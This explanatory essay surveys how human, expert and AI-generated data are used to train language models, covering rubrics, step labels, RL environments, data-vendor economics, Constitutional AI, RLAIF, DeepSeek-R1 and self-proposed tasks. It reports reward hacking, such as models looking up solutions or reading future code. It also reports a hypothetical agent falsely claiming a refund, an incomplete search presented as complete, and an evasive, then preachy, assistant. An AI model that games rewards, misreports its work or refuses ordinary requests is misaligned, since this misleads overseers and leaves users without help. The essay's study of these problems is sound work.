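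In a larger experiment, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used rubrics to train copies of an open base model with 7 billion weights on either about 20,000 medical questions or about 20,000 scientific ones, sampling 16 attempts per question. For comparison, they trained other copies with a grader that marked each answer from 1 to 10 without seeing a rubric. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a 2025 collection of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. Rubric training raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% over the comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it raised accuracy by 7%. Both are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%.

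The best results came from a grader that read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up points. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer was concise, worked less well than criteria written for each question. In a further test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional did not lower the score, which was 38.8% without the labels and 37.2% with them. This suggests that the criteria the lawyer chooses may matter more than whether she gives one 5 points or 3.

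OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics for the main experiment from reference answers. One chemistry question is about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The generated rubric awards 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility, so training would reward a model for treating the word as a real term. A chemist would probably have corrected the question or thrown it out.

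### Making criteria hard to misread

Experts' criteria can also go wrong, because the grader model applies their literal wording and may miss what the expert meant. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes how Surge AI tests for this. The expert who wrote a criterion grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict. She then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The expert rewrote the criterion to define alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the grader's verdicts then matched hers both when the poem should pass and when it should fail.

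Surge also warns against splitting a task into criteria that are too small. If the lawyer gave separate points for mentioning clause 1, clause 14 and the word "Losses", a review could earn every point and still wrongly state that the client was covered. Training on these scores would make such reviews more common.

### Labels on single steps

Some earlier work went further than rubrics and involved having people judge every step of an answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and OpenAI's annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. To keep annotators from spending time on obvious errors, OpenAI mostly showed them solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in the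 wrong answer. Experiments with simulated annotators suggested that this made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The resulting reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 98% for every step would score 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If the probability for one step dropped to 10%, the score would fall to 8%, and that step's low probability would show where the mistake was.

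OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many solutions to each test problem and let the reward model choose one. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems. On 234 questions from recent calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics exams, it chose from 100 solutions per question and got 72.9% right. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, using the large step-level model instead of human annotators to label them. Models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size.

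In these experiments, OpenAI used the reward model to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the results don't show that step labels improve a model's own reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 later learned to reason without such labels, and Gunjal and colleagues mention their high cost. Rubrics have since partly replaced them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites rubrics that deduct points for spurious steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

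### Inside an RL environment

Much professional work consists of looking things up, using software and changing records. Developers can grade a memo with a rubric, but to train a model on this other work, they need somewhere for the model to do it. Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take and everything that determines their effects. A task adds an instruction and a grader. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of a Bloomberg terminal where it has to calculate companies' growth rates. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one.

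*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that Surge AI built around a fictional online shop for computer parts. The simulated shop consists of more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, warranties, support tickets and company policies. Some are incomplete or have conflicting timestamps, as a real shop's records might. The model plays a customer support agent and has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders, processing a return or checking whether two components fit together. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, so a refund in one attempt doesn't affect the next.

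In one task, the model must find all November orders of a certain product, using a search tool that returns at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 received ten, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the full list. A person would probably have suspected there were more. The instruction doesn't mention that results may be missing. The task is useful for training because models that search again score higher than models that don't.

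The grader, also a language model, compares the final reply with criteria that experts wrote for the task, such as whether the reply points out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. The reward is the share of criteria met, but in reported results a task counts as passed only if the reply meets all of them. A grader that reads only the reply could reward an agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund, so for such tasks the developer would also want an automatic check of the shop's records.

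### Loopholes, difficulty and price

A model that finds a way to score highly without doing the task will learn to do that instead, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality. In programming tasks, models have looked up the solution online or read later versions of the code that already contained the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader. A researcher at one of the labs also complained that many of the copied websites sold as training environments are too buggy to be useful.

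Because reinforcement learning needs some initial success, several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so the developer may ask another expert to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

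The people Barber and Denain spoke to said that finding experts is easier than managing them. Buyers worry that contractors will have a language model write the tasks, and somebody has to verify that the tasks work. Good task writers also need to know what current models can and can't do. One researcher thought a heavy user of a coding assistant might be better at this than an AI researcher.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare programming tasks reach $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, but one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this estimate, because it makes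 buying expensive tasks seem a sensible way to avoid wasting computation.

A developer that bought the $300,000 environment and 300 tasks at $1,000 each would spend $600,000, and training on them would take another $720,000 of computation by Mechanize's estimate. A $20,000 copy of the environment would save $280,000, but if its bugs made the rewards meaningless, the developer would waste the $720,000 and the $300,000 spent on tasks.

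### Whether expert data raises scores

Surge AI has published the most direct results on expert-written training tasks. In one experiment, it trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 900 prompts with expert rubrics, mostly for business writing and scheduling. In another, it trained GLM 4.6, a much larger open model, with one pass through 1,000 tasks from the computer shop.

| Test | Before | After |
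|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, 4 billion weights** | | |
| New prompts of the same kind (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, following instructions | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, long conversations | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| **GLM 4.6** | | |
| New tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| BFCL Parallel, calling several tools at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
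| Toolathlon, long tasks in varied software | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The gains carried over to tests written by other organisations. Some of these closely resemble the training tasks, such as τ²-Bench Retail, which also involves serving a shop's customers. Toolathlon is less similar and includes grading coursework and managing servers. The Qwen model had trained only on single requests, yet it improved at keeping track of instructions over a whole conversation.

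Much of GLM 4.6's improvement on Toolathlon after training was in reliability. Mehta and colleagues ran all 108 tasks three times. The number the model solved every time rose from 10 to 19, and the number it solved at least once rose from 32 to 38. The extra six tasks may reflect new ability, but three attempts are far too few to tell whether they were beyond the original model.

Surge, which sells this kind of data, compared a trained model with an untrained one in both experiments. The results show that the training worked, but not that experts were necessary, because Surge didn't train another copy on cheaper tasks or machine-written rubrics. Mehta and colleagues list a comparison with simplified environments as future work. The Qwen result also comes from a single training run.

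Gunjal and colleagues varied who wrote the rubrics. They trained copies of the same base model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then scored every copy on 1,000 other conversations using the physicians' criteria.

| What the copy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| An overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| An overall mark from a grader that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
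| Machine-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics beat those a model wrote unaided by 2.8 points, but they did no better than those a model wrote using a reference answer. Expert knowledge seems to have helped, and it made little difference whether it was supplied as a rubric or as an answer that a model could turn into one. This advantage may shrink as the models that write rubrics improve. In a similar run, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers produced a score of 34.2%. Gaps of a point or two could easily be due to chance, and a model with 7 billion weights may not respond like a much larger one. But Scale AI also sells expert data, so it had no commercial reason to want machine-written rubrics to do this well.

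Training on demonstrations, in which the model imitates experts' answers, gave the worst result, possibly because imitation rewards matching the wording, whereas HealthBench gives credit for covering particular points. The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the test. The experiment is therefore better evidence about performance on HealthBench than about medical ability in general.

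Other work shows that a model can do better on expert-written tests without expert-written training data. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) used an automated method to improve machine-written rubrics, then used them to train three models on ordinary user requests. All three scored higher on the hardest HealthBench conversations than versions trained with the original rubrics. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with machine-written rubrics and beat the comparison models on research tasks and tests of expert reasoning. So the gains in Surge's experiments may have spread to new tests because of rubric training in general, regardless of who writes the rubrics.

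Surge argues that experts still have an advantage, citing RubricBench, a 2026 study in which the same grader judged correctly about 27 percentage points more often with human-written rubrics than with machine-written ones. That is a large difference, but the study did not measure how much a model improves after training on those judgments. In the HealthBench experiment, the difference after training was small.

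### The companies and their workers

Developers are buying a great deal of expert data. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. The figure comes from a financial document that The Information obtained, as relayed in a Chinese-language article by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, Mercor's monthly revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year.

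Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Micro1, a smaller company, bills customers at an annual rate of $500 million but keeps only $150–200 million after paying contractors, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. Handshake has passed $1 billion a year in revenue before paying contractors. Snorkel AI told Reuters that its annualized revenue had grown from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year. Reuters also reports strong growth at Surge AI but gives no revenue figure.

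Mercor depends heavily on a few buyers. Developers of large models supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). After a security breach in March 2026, Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. Developers are also building more environments with their own staff, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

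Mercor is trying to widen its market. It has told investors that AI developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and it plans to seek customers among Chinese developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Its purchase of Deeptune, a startup that designs RL environments, lets it sell more than experts' time. Investors seem confident, since a $750 million funding round in November 2026 valued the company at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

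The contractors' position is less secure. Mercor has around 400 full-time employees but pays contractors more than $4 million a day. At an assumed average of $50 an hour, that would buy 80,000 hours of work, or 10,000 people working eight hours each, so almost the entire workforce is temporary. A founder told Barber and Denain that the large data companies' main advantage is having people available, which lets them staff a project faster than a developer could hire. They can also disband a team quickly. If the lawyer were writing contract tasks for Meta through Mercor when Meta suspended its work, she would lose her income from that project however good her tasks were.

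Pay for individual jobs can still be good, as it was for the legal experts who worked on *LexRubric*. But a rate per item or a company's total payments don't show a typical contractor's annual earnings, because they leave out the weeks between projects and any unpaid time spent on applications and tests.

### The cost of labelling and the cost of compute

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data has become the main marginal cost of training a leading model. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the total reported cost of compute for training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The total for data was about 3.1 times the total for compute.

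Their compute figure covers only the final training run of each released model. It leaves out the experiments that came before, models that never reached the public, and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang say so in their notes, but the omission can reverse the conclusion. If final runs account for a fraction $f$ of all the compute a developer uses for research and training, then data costs $3.1f$ times as much as all of that compute. Data is the larger expense only if

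$$3.1 f > 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad f > 0.32$$

If final runs used a tenth of the compute, the data would cost 31% as much as all the compute.

The data side of the ratio is uncertain as well. Data companies' revenue includes sales of material for testing models and sales to customers that don't build leading models, but it excludes the wages of annotators and engineers whom developers employ directly. Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and attribute this largely to Mercor. But Mercor's growth from $1 million to $100 million could add only $99 million to a market in which Scale AI alone took in about $870 million. The 88-fold figure makes sense only as some average of companies' growth rates, so it is weak evidence of how fast total spending grew.

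Zhu and Kang assume a price of $100 per example in their two case studies. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, needed about $500,000 of compute for reinforcement learning on roughly 140,000 examples. At the assumed price, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. This estimate also assumes that people made every example, and Zhu and Kang acknowledge that it would not apply to examples copied from another model's answers. For SkyRL-SQL, a small model for database queries, 600 examples would have cost $60,000, compared with $360 for compute.

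Later figures, however, suggest that the largest developers spend more on compute than on human data and environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The comparison is loose because it involves two companies and one of the numbers was only under discussion. The reported annualized revenues of Mercor, Handshake, Micro1 and Snorkel AI add up to about $3.9 billion from all their customers, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's projected compute spending. Including Surge AI and Scale AI would raise the total, though probably not to $19 billion.

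Even an accurate ratio would not measure how much experts contribute to a model's ability, because the price of a lawyer's or doctor's work depends on how scarce they are rather than on what the model learns from it. Web pages cost developers far less per word than a lawyer's memo, yet the experiment that Patel published found large gains just from selecting them better. Lambert describes developers paying a lot for preference data that goes unused and so adds nothing to the final model.

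Data and compute also depend on each other. In the hypothetical purchase above, the developer spent $600,000 on the environment and tasks and $720,000 on computation, so data made up 45% of the bill. But the experts can't be credited with 45% of the improvement, because changing the model's weights required both their tasks and the computation.

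## Whether AI feedback and automatic checks can replace human labels

Developers have looked for cheaper substitutes for human labels since at least 2022. These include AI feedback, in which a language model compares or grades answers, and automatic checks, in which a program checks them. Neither requires a person to review each answer, but someone still has to decide what the model or program should look for.

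### A list of principles in place of harm labels

Anthropic's early assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this in *Constitutional AI* without collecting new labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary English and had a model apply them.

The first stage produced demonstrations. Anthropic started with a model trained through RLHF only to be helpful, so when someone asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. Anthropic then prompted the model to point out what was harmful in its reply, and prompted it again to rewrite the reply accordingly. The rewritten reply warned that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The model revised its reply to each request four times, with a randomly chosen principle each time.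 Anthropic then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage produces comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request. A feedback model receives both as a multiple-choice question along with one of the principles, for example that it should choose the reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Suppose it gives option A a probability of 0.60 and option B 0.20. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.75 and 0.25. If $q$ is A's share, the reward model's loss for this pair is

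$$L = -q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = q$, so with $q = 0.75$, training moves the reward model toward a score difference of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. An ordinary human label sets $q$ to 1, and the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results from these graded labels than from rounding them to 0 or 1. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning first, it put nearly all the probability on one option, so they limited $q$ to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target difference at ln 1.5, or 0.41. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

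Crowdworkers rated the final assistant as less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, whereas the workers who produced the older labels had simply picked the more harmless one. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to better instructions, which human labellers could also have followed. Too much training also made the assistant preachy, and it began telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

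The feedback model supplied 182,831 comparisons about harm. People still supplied all 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, and wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests.

### The same comparisons from people and from a model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared human and AI feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one Google model on human preferences and another on a larger model's preferences between the same answers.

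For one task, the larger model received a Reddit post, two summaries and a request to explain which was better. After the model wrote its explanation, software recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. The order of the summaries affected the result, so the researchers swapped them, asked again and averaged the two results. A summary that got 0.7 when it came first and 0.5 when it came second received a label of 0.6.

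| Human judgment | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and people who compared the two models' summaries directly chose each model's summary half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

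They also tried training without the reward model. A small model rated each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and its average rating served as the reward. For helpfulness, the rater was identical to the model at the start of training, yet people preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's 66% of the time. This would make sense if the model was better at recognising a good answer than at writing one.

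*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The effect of this replacement depends on how closely the two agree and how their differences affect training. If annotators each choose the worse of two contract reviews 30% of the time, independently of one another, the majority of 15 annotators will be right 95% of the time. But if a judge model always prefers the longer review, asking it 15 times won't correct the error when the longer review is worse. The survey also cites a 2026 method that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and provably recovers human preferences under certain conditions.

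Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback has spread from preference labels to evaluation and rubric grading.

### Reasoning without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on its base model, without SFT. In a short template, DeepSeek instructed the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using the tags. DeepSeek didn't use a reward model for reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training.

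DeepSeek's collection of checkable problems included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Even checkable questions give an imperfect signal, since a random guess on a four-option question earns the full reward a quarter of the time.

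DeepSeek used GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. Its version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage of attempt $i$, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a model redrafts the definition of "Losses" in the lawyer's supply agreement four times. A program gives a reward of 1 if the new definition mentions data breaches and 0 otherwise, and only one draft passes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The successful draft gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other three gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The gradient step makes every token in the successful draft more likely and every token in the others less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

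More generally, if a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, each success gets

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. If only one succeeds, its advantage is √15, or 3.87, while if 15 succeed, each has an advantage of 0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a routine one.

The algorithm depends entirely on the check. A draft that mentions data breaches only to exclude them again would also get +1.73, because the program just searches for the words. The lawyer would spot this at once.

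R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model also began to write longer answers and go back over its work, although no annotator had shown it how. DeepSeek suggests that human demonstrations can hold a model back, because people often leave out the reflecting and checking that led to their answer.

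R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but its base model had already seen many examples of people and other models solving problems. DeepSeek says the pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. It believes this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then pick out.

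### What DeepSeek put back

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model to make R1, this time using several kinds of human and human-derived data.

Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

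DeepSeek then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning examples, for which the model wrote several solutions and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. Some of these came from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. When a model had written out its thinking, annotators checked its output for accuracy.

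In the last stage, DeepSeek combined automatic checks with two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3 instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. It trained the safety model on 106,000 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines.

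| Test | R1-Zero | After the rewritten examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| ArenaHard, general requests | 53.6% | 77.0% | 92.3% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code | 12.2% | 6.7% | 53.3% |

The mathematics and science scores suggest that R1-Zero already had most of the reasoning ability. The few thousand rewritten examples helped the model follow instructions but temporarily made it worse at mathematics. The additional data mattered more for practical coding and general requests.

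Some of the ArenaHard gain may come from learning to score well under the benchmark's prompt format, because GPT-4 judges the benchmark and DeepSeek-V3 had used the same format to judge the training pairs. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, it relied on human annotation to create training examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

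DeepSeek concludes that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation matter more than large-scale annotation. Its results support this for mathematics, but building the checkers also took human work. For programming contests without public tests, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests, which DeepSeek filtered using contest submissions that programmers had already written. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed and kept those that caught incorrect ones.

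### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of human and AI labels. This hides the main advantage of AI labels, which is that a developer can buy a great many for the price of one human label. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead gave human and AI labels equal budgets.

The researchers trained three open base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to give helpful replies or to summarise Reddit posts. To make the synthetic data, a language model with 8 billion weights played a user with a randomly chosen persona and wrote two answers. Another model, with 32 billion weights, compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the answer it chose more often was labelled as preferred. They fine-tuned each base model on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to the pairs.

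| | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each | $1.30 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Number for $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| Number for $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |

At every matched budget, from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did as well as or better than every human source. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data limited the results, since all of it came from one small generator and one judge.

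Results from human data improved slowly at first but kept improving as more was added. With a $13,000 budget, enough for 10,000 human comparisons, the best human dataset passed the highest synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data, and a small amount did harm. Qwen's win rate on summaries was 41% before training, 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and 53% after 12,000.

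In the two cases where human data did better, 10,000 human comparisons would have had to cost about 10 cents each to fit within the $1,000 budget, which no plausible wage would allow. But a developer that already spends millions on a model may care more about reaching the highest possible quality than about getting most of it cheaply.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. The researchers spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Even the 95% split bought about 64,000 synthetic comparisons and only 9,500 human ones. On summaries, Llama models trained on the mixtures won between 52% and 56% of the time, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic run.

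Human datasets also differ widely in how their preferences were collected. Training on SHP made all three models worse. Its preferences came from the scores of Reddit comments, which can reflect humour or visibility as much as helpfulness. For HelpSteer3, the best human dataset, annotators compared an assistant's answers under explicit guidelines.

These results may not apply directly to the leading models. The trained models had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the generator was small too. A stronger generator might raise the point at which synthetic data stops helping, but it would also cost more. The price of human data is an estimate based on a 2022 study, in which Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 conversations. Varying the price between $1.00 and $1.60 made little difference, but hiring experts such as lawyers would cost far more.

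A language model also decided which answers were better in the final test. It may have preferred some of the same qualities as the model that labelled the synthetic data, which would favour the models trained on that data. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the AI judge 72% and 76% of the time and with each other 80%. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so it is hard to know what a correct judgment would be. Length bias doesn't seem to explain the result, since the models trained on synthetic data gave shorter answers on average.

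### Small amounts of human data

Banerjee and colleagues mixed large amounts of both kinds of data, so their results don't show whether a few well-chosen human examples would help. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested this on eight datasets for fact-checking and for answering questions about a text. They kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced a growing share of the human examples with ones written by GPT-3.5.

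Replacing up to 90% of the human training examples with synthetic ones usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. The tests of this last step used 5,000 examples on most of the datasets, and including 125 human examples reliably improved on purely synthetic training. The pattern held when stronger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated the synthetic data.

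To put a value on the human examples, Ashok and May first fitted a curve for purely synthetic training, $y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$, where $x$ is the number of examples and $y$ the score. They then added 200 human examples, measured the new score $y^*$, and calculated how many synthetic examples would be needed to reach it:

$$x^* = e^{(y^* - a_0)/a_1}$$

| Dataset | Extra synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones (median) | Per human example |
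|---|---|---|
| FEVER, fact-checking | 237 | about 1 |
| ROPES, reasoning about a text | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI, whether one statement follows from another | 16,905 | 85 |
| FairyTaleQA, questions about stories | 36,901 | 185 |

A human example is the better buy when it costs less than the synthetic examples needed to match it. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, a human comparison cost about 127 times as much as a synthetic one. At that ratio, human examples would be worth buying only for FairyTaleQA, even though a single human example can be much more valuable than a synthetic one. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies priced different kinds of work and the larger estimates depend on extending the curve far beyond the data.

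A newer experiment used an even smaller human share. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wanted a model to answer questions in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts looked for questions that existing models answered unacceptably, and wrote, edited or approved better answers. They added about 2,800 examples to a fine-tuning set of 2.94 million, or roughly one in a thousand.

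Three senior experts then compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the model trained with the added examples in 51.3% of judgments and the model trained without them in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. Also adding about 5,400 preference pairs made no statistically significant difference.

The result shows that a few examples aimed at known failures can noticeably change a model's answers, at least in a model with 4 billion weights. But the judges had also led the teams that created the examples, and they often disagreed about individual questions. Sencar and colleagues didn't test whether a model could have written equally good examples from the experts' principles, an approach Constitutional AI suggests. Language models had written nearly a fifth of the answers in the expert set, and the experts had approved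 those answers without changes.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

R1-Zero learned to reason without demonstrations, but it still needed tens of thousands of problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own problems. It proposes programming tasks and tries to solve them, while software runs the code to establish the right answers.

Each task consists of a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The model gets two of these and has to work out the third, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. Suppose the model proposes a program that reverses a list and removes duplicates, with the input [3, 1, 3]. Python runs the program and records the result. The model then has to predict that result without running the code, and Python checks its prediction.

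A model rewarded only for correct answers would have every reason to set itself easy tasks. Zhao and colleagues therefore reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a task, the proposer receives

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

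A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. Impossible and trivial tasks earn nothing. The best task is therefore one the model solves only occasionally, much like the tasks Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to buy.

Two models with 7 billion weights improved by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although they trained only on code tasks. The best results across mathematics and programming were 1.8 points above those of earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected problems. Although this lead is small, matching those models suggests that human-selected problems may be replaceable where code can establish the answer. A Llama-based version sometimes produced reasoning that the researchers found worrying, so they call for safety-aware training in future work.

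The method can't be applied directly to contract law, where a second model would have to judge the answers. Any mistake in the judge's understanding of contracts would affect both the tasks and the answers.

### Replacing labels and removing human input

Each of these methods removes a particular kind of human work. A developer that no longer pays for one kind of label may still depend on people to train the model.

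| Method | What it replaces | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Comparisons about harm | Principles, many of the requests, all comparisons about helpfulness |
| RLAIF | Preference comparisons | Instructions for the judge, posts and conversations, SFT data |
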